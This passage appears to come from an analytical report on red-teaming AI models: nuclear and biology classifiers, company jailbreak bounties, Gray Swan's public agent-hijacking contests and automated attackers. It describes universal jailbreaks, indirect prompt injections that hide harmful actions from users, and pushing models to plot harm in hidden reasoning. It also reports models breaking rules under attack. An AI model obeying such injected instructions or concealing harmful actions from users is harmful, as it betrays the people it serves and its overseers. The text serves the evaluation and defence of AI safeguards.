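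To test the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and the two organizations repeated the cycle to improve the classifier. NNSA kept its classified information, and Anthropic didn't have to hand over its users' conversations.

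The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out, labelled the other 5.2% as benign. It flagged none of the harmless prompts, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These results imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, so a set of 300 would have contained only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have roughly a one-in-eleven chance of flagging none of the 80. False flags matter because almost all real conversations are harmless. In real use the classifier did wrongly flag some conversations about events in the Middle East, which Anthropic cleared with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together.

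Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the safeguard security theatre. She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. But people have assembled secrets from public material before. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. In 1979 a court temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had put together from interviews and public information. Zhang and Henderson think that a model's output could break the law applied in that case, though they acknowledge that the ruling doesn't bind other courts. A model might therefore produce secrets it was never given, but these cases don't show that Claude can. NNSA's testers may know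 whether it can, but their findings are secret.

The legal argument is much weaker outside the nuclear domain. Biologists can lawfully discuss most of what journals publish about dangerous pathogens, and no equivalent rule makes such knowledge secret from the start. Organisers of biological tests may still have good reasons to limit who takes part, but the law seldom requires it.

### Government testing institutes

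Government institutes can employ specialists and use classified information, and they have no product to sell. Britain's AISI tests models before and after release with the developers' agreement. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (UK AISI, October 2026) describes three years of testing with industry and AISI's US counterpart. In it, AISI proposes to help write best practice that could later inform formal standards, but says it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. It also warns that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model, which suggests that a test shortly before release may come too late.

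The US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department and until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The name changed after a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*).

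CAISI has a role in the administration's voluntary framework for testing models before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models in August 2026. In June, a House committee had advanced a bill to put the testing body into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

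CAISI has few resources and unsettled leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, a replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is filling in. It has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there. Critics fear that political pressure could change or bury findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring more money and attention. Vetting testers for expertise and loyalty doesn't make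 the institution that employs them independent.

### Slow, costly and narrow

Panels take time, and developers may release new models while a panel is still working. NNSA started testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June. Supporters reply that experts needn't start again with each model, because developers can turn the experts' questions into automated tests. OpenAI used testers' prompts as the starting point for tests of GPT-4 and of DALL-E 3, its image generator. Such tests work for dangers the experts have already identified but may miss an ability that only a newer model has, so someone still has to question each new model directly.

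Cost is a weaker objection for large developers, which can easily afford a small panel. At a hypothetical rate of $500 an hour, 150 hours of expert time would cost $75,000, plus the cost of the developer's own staff and a secure interface. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that smaller organisations may not be able to run such red teaming at scale. A government institute could test models for several smaller developers, but only if it has enough staff, which is doubtful for CAISI on its present budget.

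The most serious objection is that panels come from a narrow circle. Specialists who trained together may share blind spots, and the developer that hires them often decides which dangers they consider. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and the policies tended to focus on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattack. The scores measure written commitments, so companies may do more in practice. Still, a panel that considers only the company's categories will miss the risks the company left out.

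Supporters can answer that an organiser can widen a panel without an open call by adding scientists from distant fields, like the winners in Jeppesen and Lakhani's study, and by leaving part of the exercise unscripted. Ahmad and colleagues also recommend varying testers' backgrounds, countries and languages. These measures still depend on the organiser knowing whom to invite.

Using a small panel also affects whom the public has to trust. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI named four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that would get "deep access" to its internal systems, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Their first assignments mostly concern whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't, rather than whether models can help with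 weapons. OpenAI could hardly give thousands of strangers the same access, and the evaluators are due to publish reports. But OpenAI chose all four, and people without that access can't repeat the tests.

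## Programmes that take open applications but screen entrants

Screened-application programmes take open applications but show dangerous material only to applicants who pass screening. The aim is to find testers whom organisers wouldn't have known to invite to a small panel, and to give them material that couldn't safely be shared with the public.

In the biology bounties that Anthropic and OpenAI run, applicants mostly attack products that the public already uses. The companies therefore screen applicants to protect the list of dangerous questions, the answers that a successful attack would produce, and the attack itself, rather than the model.

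### Anthropic's biology bounty

Anthropic began with a small bounty programme for invited researchers. In August 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard it had not yet released, and let experienced security researchers apply. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), Anthropic would not accept flaws that could not be repeated. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios that many earlier bounties had excluded jailbreaks, and that people broadly recognised that all models then in use were "jailbreakable to some extent".

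In the next round, Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum bounty to $25,000 and tested a new version of its Constitutional Classifiers. These programs check conversations against a written list of permitted and forbidden content, and can stop an answer while the model is still producing it. Anthropic brought back researchers from the previous year and asked for applications from experienced red-teamers and people with proven skill at jailbreaking. It kept the round invitation-only so that it could respond to submissions promptly. When the round ended in May 2025, participants moved to a new programme on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic now runs the bounty continuously, with a maximum of $35,000.

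Anthropic reviews application forms as they arrive. Successful applicants sign an NDA and join through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations. They get free access to the protected model but may use it only for authorised testing. To earn the full reward, an entrant must find one method that gets highly specific answers across Anthropic's private set of biological questions. Anthropic scores the answers for detail and accuracy, and pays on a sliding scale at its sole discretion.

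The NDA bars participants from revealing the jailbreaks, the questions, how the classifiers work, anything about the models or who else is taking part. Anthropic may keep, share and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely. Besides collecting jailbreaks, it uses the programme for purposes such as checking whether its monitoring notices the attacks. It also wants people who find a jailbreak online to have one legitimate place to report it.

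The fixed questions let Anthropic admit people who know little biology. Anthropic supplies the questions and marks the answers, so entrants don't have to know which questions are dangerous or judge whether an answer is correct. In an open-ended search, an amateur can have no chance of finding a flaw, in large part because they can't do these two things. Experts still have to write the questions and mark the answers, but a few can do this for many entrants, who only need to be good at getting past safeguards.

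### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI opened its first biology bounty in July 2025 for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user. Entrants looked for a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions in a new conversation. OpenAI invited red-teamers it had already vetted and also took applications from researchers with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk (*Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025). Applicants gave their name, affiliation and a brief track record, and wrote a 150-word plan.

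OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the ten questions and the rewards but required that the winning prompt not trigger moderation. Later rounds changed more.

| Round opened | Model | Test | Main rewards | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 for one prompt that clears them all; $10,000 for doing it with several | Until 29 July 2025 |
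| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry, without setting off moderation | As before | Until 15 September 2025 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop application only | Five questions on biology, without setting off moderation | $25,000 for one prompt that clears them all | Until 22 June 2026 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | OpenAI's preset biology challenge | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Continuous |

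When OpenAI made the bounty continuous in July 2026, it doubled the top reward for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It didn't explain the increase, but it may have found jailbreaks getting harder to produce, wanted more skilled people to apply, or wanted to outbid Anthropic. OpenAI now asks new applicants only for their name, affiliation and experience, and earlier applicants don't need to apply again.

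In late October 2026 OpenAI's public terms were still the July version, which lists no model newer than GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September. It had promised to tell its researchers about changes in scope, so the programme may cover newer models without the public knowing.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in these private rounds. According to Help Net Security, outsiders may report hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information (including a model's hidden reasoning), and ways around account bans. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its public security bounty, but it gives an email address for reporting them.

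A likely reason for the split is that a researcher can demonstrate a hijacked agent harmlessly, for example by making it open the wrong page, but can only demonstrate a biological jailbreak by getting the model to produce an answer that its safeguards should block. If anyone could enter, OpenAI would have to give strangers the questions and pay them to collect such answers.

### Gray Swan's public and private arenas

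Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs a public Arena, an online platform where people compete for prizes by getting AI models to break their rules. Every model there has its guardrails on, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Gray Swan also runs private arenas for the leading AI developers, sometimes using models without guardrails. Participants in the private arenas have been vetted and have signed NDAs.

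The public Arena also helps Gray Swan find testers. When the company relaunched it in October 2026, it offered beginners' challenges, certificates, and invitations for the best performers to work on real testing projects. The highest scorer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. A lawyer would probably not get through an application form about experience in AI security or biological risk, however good they were at fooling models. A contest lets such people show their skill before anyone looks at their qualifications. But a high score isn't evidence that someone can be trusted with an unguarded model, so Gray Swan still needs the vetting and the NDA.

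This way of recruiting may become less productive. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to test the leading models has shrunk, because attacking an AI agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan's online community has stayed at about 15,000 people, which he said was only because the company worked to keep them. Using money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, the relaunch contest offers $300,000 in prizes for attacks that hide instructions in material an agent will read. Such attacks are a serious security problem, but doing well in the contest doesn't show that an entrant knows any biology.

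Anthropic runs a related programme for cybersecurity professionals, which it revised in October 2026. The programme has three tiers of access, each with its own checks, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Individual researchers can apply to the first if they have a record of reporting software flaws. Only organisations can apply to the second, which allows authorised attacks on computer systems. The third has the fewest restrictions, and Anthropic and the US government together vet each member. The members mostly use the models to find flaws in software, not in the models themselves, but a biology programme could be arranged similarly, with proven applicants moving on to versions with fewer safeguards.

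### What a fixed set of questions can miss

When nobody clears a set of five questions, the organiser learns only that these entrants couldn't get detailed answers to those five in the time they had. More entrants wouldn't reveal a danger missing from the list, since they would all be attacking the same questions.

The questions that bounty entrants are paid to attack usually reflect dangers the company already recognises. Stelling and colleagues found that the median company scored only 16% on its safety policy's commitments to identify risks. A bounty can't make up for that weakness, because entrants have no reason to go beyond the set questions.

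A fixed list of questions may also become less informative as the developer uses it. If the company fixes each weakness that entrants find and then tests the same questions again, its safeguards may improve faster on those questions than in general. OpenAI and Anthropic can replace questions to prevent this, but the lists are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether they do. Replacing questions also makes rounds harder to compare, because a lower success rate could mean either better safeguards or harder questions. OpenAI's rounds are already difficult to compare because it moved from ten questions to five.

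Companies use bounties to test safeguards and bring in specialists to find out what a model can do, so they can answer that they don't rely on bounties to discover new dangers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, for example, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it in November 2026. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions, including one with the biological filters around the model switched off and one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version without the filters rarely refused requests on its test of screening evasion, whereas earlier models without the filters had refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request.

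Bounty entrants would almost certainly have missed this weakness, because they attack the finished product, and every version with full safeguards refused the requests throughout SecureBio's assessment. SecureBio used a prepared set of requests, as the bounties do, but found the weakness because it could test one layer of protection without the others. The case is therefore better evidence for deeper access than for open-ended questioning. Developers could reasonably keep the fixed list for bounties, provided that someone else looks for what the list leaves out.

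### Rewarding only universal jailbreaks

In Anthropic's 2024 test, none of the 183 active participants found one jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected to that goal in *Constitutional Classifiers*, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps in the protection.

The arithmetic supports him. If a method succeeds on 70% of dangerous questions, and its success on one doesn't affect its success on another, it has about a 3% chance of clearing ten questions (0.7^10) and a 17% chance of clearing five (0.7^5). The organiser would probably record a failed attack in either case, although anyone with the method could get most of the answers they wanted. The true chances would be higher, because a method that works on one biology question probably works on similar ones.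 Still, requiring a method to clear every question hides the difference between one that works on most of them and one that doesn't work at all.

Developers pay something for partial results. OpenAI offers smaller awards at its discretion, though in 2026 it dropped the $10,000 prize for clearing the questions with several prompts. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are. In both cases, entrants don't know in advance how much a partly successful method will earn, so someone who has one may decide it isn't worth reporting.

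Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defends the company's emphasis on universal jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks get only borderline requests past the classifiers, which Anthropic sets to block many harmless requests as a safety margin. Others unlock one harmful behaviour, and Anthropic usually rates these as low to moderate in severity because the attacker can't do much else with them. This argument is good for biological weapons, where an attacker needs many correct answers in a row, but weaker for cyberattacks, where a single serious software flaw can be enough.

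The withdrawal of Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, suggests that narrow jailbreaks can matter even when they do little harm. Amazon researchers reported a way past the model's cyber safeguards that got it to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality quickly enough, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned in July.

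Anthropic's own tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Techzine's *Fix this code* reports that Katie Moussouris, a founder of bug bounty programmes who read the Amazon report, denied that it described a jailbreak. The finding would have earned nothing under a rule that rewards only universal jailbreaks, yet it took a leading model off the market for over two weeks, partly because the government and the company had no agreed way to judge its severity.

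Anthropic has since drafted a scale for this purpose with several other companies, and opened a channel on HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. The draft scale rates each jailbreak from 0 to 4, based on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easily someone could find it and turn it into an attack. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools goes straight to level 0, as the Amazon finding probably would if Anthropic's tests are right. One that works on a single software flaw scores zero for breadth, but reviewers can raise its overall level if what it produces is dangerous enough.

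With this scale, Anthropic largely concedes Willison's point for cyberattacks, but its biology bounty is still mainly for universal jailbreaks. A similar scale would be harder to apply to biology because reviewers can't safely check whether an answer works.

### What the companies publish

Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have published how many people apply to their standing biology bounties, how many they admit, or how many have earned a reward. The admission figures would help show how open these programmes are. A bounty that accepts nine applicants in ten is close to an open call, whereas one that accepts one in a hundred, mostly people the company already knew, is effectively a vetted panel with a public application form.

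Anthropic has published some results from particular rounds, including the figures for its 2024 test. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams earned $55,000 in the public demo of February 2025, one of them with a universal jailbreak. SecurityWeek reported that an outside bounty for Fable 5, lasting more than 1,000 hours, had produced no universal jailbreak.

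That last figure is hard to interpret, because 1,000 hours could mean 20 skilled people working for 50 hours each or 200 beginners trying for five hours each, and the first would be a much harder test. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* adds that, by Anthropic's own account, AISI had made early progress towards a universal jailbreak. The company deserves credit for disclosing this, since readers who knew only the bounty result might have thought the safeguards were stronger than they were.

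OpenAI seems to have published no results from its biology bounty, so outsiders don't know whether anyone has won the top prize. There is an obvious reason to withhold the details of a working jailbreak, but it doesn't apply to how many people applied, how many were admitted or how many hours they spent. Anthropic has published figures like these for single rounds without apparent harm.

People who stay outside the bounties can still publish what they find. When a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, SecurityWeek reported. If the researcher had reported this through the bounty instead, the NDA would probably have kept both the claim and the reply private.

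## Whether larger crowds find flaws that specialists miss

Anthropic has probably come closest to testing this directly. It held two contests, one for invited testers and one open to anyone, on versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that stop its Claude models from answering dangerous questions. The invited testers failed to beat the filters in two months, while the public beat them in a week. But Anthropic changed much more than the entry rules between the contests, which weakens the result as evidence for crowds.

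### Anthropic's invited test and public demo

In the 2024 invited test, Anthropic set ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all of them in detail. It estimates that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, but none succeeded.

The public demo ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions. By Anthropic's count, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did so in the last two days. One, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak. Another used a nearly universal jailbreak but had to change it substantially for some questions. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne.

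Anthropic's chart of the demo shows 339 people passing the first question and four passing the eighth. The chart probably leaves out people who passed none, so the crowd may have been larger than 339.

| | Invited test, 2024 | Public demo, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Time spent | More than 3,000 hours in two months | About 3,700 hours in a week |
| Safeguard | A prototype that also blocked many harmless questions | A later version that blocked far fewer harmless questions |
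| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Questions | Ten | Eight |
| Prizes | Up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak | $10,000 for the first entrant to clear every question, $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The change to the safeguard may matter most. The prototype refused so many harmless questions that Anthropic doubted it was practical to deploy, and a filter that blocks more of everything is presumably harder to get past. The later version raised refusals of ordinary users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic believes the two versions were similarly robust, but it bases this on automated tests. Developers hold contests with human attackers partly because automated tests can give misleading results.

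An automated grader also marked demo entrants' answers immediately. It made some mistakes, but it let people see quickly whether a change to their method had helped. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to find this out by following the model's instructions, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them once it noticed an attack. Nearly every difference, including the larger prize, favoured the public, while the invited testers' main advantage was having more time.

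Luck could explain the result too. The demo produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the invited testers had been equally productive, they would have had about a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. The difference between one jailbreak and none is therefore very weak evidence of which group was better, even before allowing for the differences in the table.

Two smaller conclusions seem safe. An open call can attract people able to beat a strong filter within a week. And two months of failure by a skilled group doesn't prove that nobody can succeed, especially if the developer changes the safeguard afterwards.

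The tests can't show whether a crowd would notice dangers that a virologist would miss. Anthropic invited people who were good at jailbreaking, not weapons scientists, and wrote the questions for both groups, so in effect the tests compared one group of jailbreakers with a larger one.

HackerOne, which helped run the demo, credits its community with finding "flaws others might miss", but it has a financial interest in that claim because it sells access to the community. The Fable 5 tests point the other way, since AISI's professionals made progress where the outside bounty found no universal jailbreak. But nobody seems to have published how many hours AISI spent or how much help it had.

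### Gray Swan's contests of 2025 and 2026

Gray Swan's public contests involve many more successful attacks than Anthropic's did, so they better show what happens as a crowd keeps attacking. They mostly test AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks for someone.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by staff of Gray Swan and AISI, describes a contest held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by trying to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. In one, entrants had to get an agent working as a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. Some prizes rewarded the number of successes, and others speed or being first. Entrants attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts. They got every model to break its rules on every type of task, usually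 many times.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller and stricter contest. Indirect prompt injections are instructions hidden in something an agent will read, such as an email. Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, competing for $40,000 in prizes. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply did not reveal this to the user.

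After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, about 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic had proposed the contest, but entrants didn't know which model they were attacking. They knew the exact action they had to trigger and could read the whole conversation beforehand, which few real attackers could do, so the rates are best treated as an upper limit for attacks of this kind.

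NIST, the parent institute of the US testing centre CAISI, calls such competitions "a unique way to assess how secure today's AI systems are", but CAISI staff helped write the paper, so this isn't an independent endorsement.

### Successes that keep rising

For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off. This appears to strongly support testing with ever more people, because it would mean that the ten-thousandth attempt was about as likely to reveal something as the hundredth.

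But a success in this contest was an attack that worked, and many attacks can exploit the same weakness. Dziemian and colleagues removed only identical attacks on the same model and scenario, so an entrant could reword a successful attack and score again. They found one family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. For several models, the number of successes also began to rise faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because entrants were reusing an effective method that one of them had found.

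Entrants attacked Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000 times and succeeded about 60 times, but in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If those successes had been spread randomly across scenarios, about 30 scenarios would have had at least one. A developer who watched only the total number of successes would overestimate how many new weaknesses the crowd was finding.

The number of people attacking a model is different from the number of attempts they make. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between how many people attacked a model and how often attacks succeeded. However, most models drew between 130 and 160 people, a range too narrow to show whether 1,000 attackers would do better than 100.

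### A few testers do most of the work

The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for the other 414. Results at the 2023 DEF CON exercise were also lopsided.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. The figures fit persistence just as well. If the same 50 people were responsible for 88% of both attempts and successes, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everybody else and stood out mainly by trying about 60 times as often. (The top 50 may not be the same people on both measures, so this is only a guess.)

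Skill shows more clearly in the attacks that also worked in other scenarios and on other models. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of these attacks. In four of them, one person wrote every attack, and it was a different person each time.

Attacks that worked on strong models were also far more useful than attacks that worked on weak ones. The 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 that Dziemian and colleagues kept for later testing succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A developer may therefore learn more from a few dozen attacks that beat a strong model than from thousands that beat a weak one.

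An organiser that wants to skip the crowd and hire the best 50 doesn't know who they are until they have entered. Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the Melbourne lawyer who led the original Arena just happened to be good at tricking models. Once a contest has found such people, the organiser could work with only a few of them.

Fredrikson also said that in 2024 skilled entrants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. He thinks the pool of testers has shrunk since then, but that an undergraduate without a technical background could still become competent fairly quickly.

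He has a commercial interest in much of this. Gray Swan sells testing to AI developers and needs people to keep entering its contests, so it benefits when outsiders believe an amateur can win. His admission that the pool is shrinking is easier to believe because it doesn't flatter a company that depends on the pool. But Gray Swan also sells an automated attacker, which looks more attractive if skilled people are scarce.

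### The contest of October and November 2026

Gray Swan's $300,000 contest might have helped settle some of this. It ran for three weeks, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Entrants attacked agents in the kind of software that companies use. The rules required a person to operate each agent being tested, and Gray Swan said it would bar anyone who ignored a misbehaving agent.

Gray Swan and its sponsors appear to have published no results by the second half of November. One sponsor, Reflection, described the contest in *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) as the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date, but gave no figures. The prize money was larger than in the 2025 contests. Whether the crowd was larger is unknown, and it may not have been if Fredrikson is right about the shrinking pool.

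When the results come, the number of distinct weaknesses entrants found would be more useful than the number of successes, which will probably make the headlines. It would also be more useful to know how many weaknesses only one person found, and whether those people had entered before. If newcomers found most of these rare weaknesses, that would be good evidence for keeping contests open.

### What software bounties suggest

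Software companies have paid outsiders to find flaws for much longer. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017), Thomas Maillart and colleagues studied public bounty programmes and found that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same product falls quickly. Higher rewards can hardly make up for this. Researchers therefore have good reason to move to new programmes, where easy flaws remain, and managers have good reason to recruit as many people as they can, because each new person brings different knowledge.

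This is a better argument for crowds than the rising line in Gray Swan's contest. It implies that after 100 hours of one person's work, a company gets more from a second person than from another 100 hours of the first. Microsoft's software bounty is consistent with this. Its 562 paid researchers averaged about four and a half reports each over a year, though a few of them may have sent in dozens.

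A software company can usually repair a flaw and normally pays only the first person to report it, so easy finds run out. Gray Swan, by contrast, paid for many successes against models that stayed the same throughout the contest, which may be why successes there kept pace with attempts while Maillart and colleagues saw returns fall. A bounty for universal jailbreaks is closer to the software case, since the developer can adjust its filters after each report and entrants then have to find something new.

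Many software companies also run private bounties for invited researchers alongside public ones, but comparing the results is fair only if both groups attacked the same product, at the same stage, for the same money. Companies often start with a private programme and open it later, so the invited researchers have already found the easiest flaws by the time the public joins. Nobody seems to have published a comparison for AI models that avoids this problem, and Anthropic's two tests don't avoid it either.

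### Whether automated attackers can replace the crowd

Crowds are useful partly because they try many different attacks, and a computer can do that more cheaply. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, is a model trained to break other models. Reflection hired Gray Swan to use it on Beam, a model that anyone can download. Shade tried each scenario up to 200 times. The scenarios included 50 on biological weapons and 50 on chemical weapons. A second model graded most of the answers.

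Shade's attempts rarely worked in biology and chemistry, where it succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios. It eventually succeeded in most of the scenarios involving cyberattacks, influence operations, other harmful content and agent hijacking. A small panel could hardly make thousands of attempts across so many subjects each time a developer updated its model.

Yet Shade, an automated attacker, learned partly from attacks that people had used on the public Arena. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 public contests and 8.5 million conversations with testers, from which Gray Swan takes attacks for its tests. An automated attacker can apply the crowd's ideas more widely than the crowd could. It may also find new attacks, but its 200 attempts come from one program and follow similar patterns, so they should not count as 200 independent testers in the formula for a crowd's chance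 of finding a flaw.

It is unclear how long the crowd's attacks keep working. The attacks collected in the 2025 contest also worked on two newer models that weren't part of it, but developers can train their models against known attacks. If people stopped entering contests, Shade would probably become less useful over time, and nobody outside Gray Swan can say how fast.

Anthropic's demo is one example of people finding a flaw after an automated test had given reassuring results. Shortly before the demo, Anthropic tried 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks on Claude, which worked 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. In the demo, a team of two then found a universal jailbreak within a week. A modern automated attacker might have found the same jailbreak, because the test used prompts prepared in advance while Shade keeps searching until it runs out of attempts,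 but nobody has reported trying this.

Automated systems are improving at related work. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, a study it carried out with Stanford in December 2025 found that AI agents built for the purpose could outperform most human professionals at breaking into a real organisation's computer network, at much lower cost. Breaking into a network is different from fooling a model, though, and the few people who did better than the agents may be the ones worth hiring.

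Developers still use human testers. Reflection paid for 1,500 hours of outside human testing on Beam in addition to using Shade. Those hours covered 13 categories of harm, or about 115 hours each if Reflection divided them evenly. It didn't separate the flaws that only people found from those that Shade also found, so it's unclear how much the human testers added. OpenAI is also combining human and automated testing. In November 2026 it raised its top reward for software flaws to nearly $172,000 and planned a security sprint in which outside researchers would work with AI tools, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026).

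### Hijacked agents are not biology

Most of the evidence from large crowds is about hijacking agents. Gray Swan's two big contests were about agents that broke their rules or obeyed the wrong person. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a contest on the same subject, held between December 2024 and February 2025, in which researchers attacked particular defences.

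Agent hijacking suits crowds because a program can check the result. In 39 of the 41 scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues used, software checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, such as deleting a file or sending a message. Anyone could enter, and no expert had to read the 271,588 conversations. No program can check in the same way whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work. The organisers of a hijacking contest also choose the harmful action beforehand, so entrants never have to recognise a danger themselves.

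Exceptions include Anthropic's demo, which concerned chemical weapons but used questions that Anthropic chose, and Gray Swan's Dangerous Reasoning Challenge, whose scenarios included chemical and biological threats. Entrants in the challenge tried to get models to plan harm in their private reasoning while keeping their visible replies innocent. A success there shows that a person can push a model into plotting, but not that the plot would work. Gray Swan's tracker measures the strength of biological and chemical safeguards using private question sets that it has run on 54 models.

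Some of what crowds learn about agents probably carries over to biology, since Shade learned from the Arena and Reflection judged Shade a reasonable test of biological safeguards. The contests therefore give fair support to the claim that open entry finds people who are good at getting past protections. They give almost no support to the claim that a crowd would find dangerous biological capabilities that a panel of biologists had missed. Gray Swan's 62,000 successes are evidence about a different problem, so they don't make a good argument for open biological testing.

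### An experiment that would settle it

A good experiment would give specialists in the subject, people who answered an open call, and an automated attacker the same version of a model, with the same safeguards, total hours and pay. Each would work through a fixed list of questions, as in the bounties, and also search freely for anything dangerous. Experts would mark all the answers by the same standard, without knowing which group had sent them in.

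The organiser couldn't safely do this with real biological weapons. It could instead train a model to refuse questions about a harmless subject that also takes years to learn, such as cheese-making, and recruit food scientists as the specialists. It could leave gaps in the safeguards on purpose, so that it knew what there was to find. This would miss whatever is peculiar to weapons, but it would test the main question in dispute, whether outsiders notice things that experts in a field don't.

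The organiser should count distinct flaws rather than successful attacks, and should use the overlap between the two groups to estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose the specialists find 20 flaws, the crowd finds 30, and 15 are the same, making 35 in all. The crowd found three-quarters of the specialists' flaws. If it also found three-quarters of all the flaws there are, the total is about 40, and about five remain unfound. This estimate assumes that the groups searched independently. If both looked in the same obvious places, they would share more finds and the true number left would be higher.

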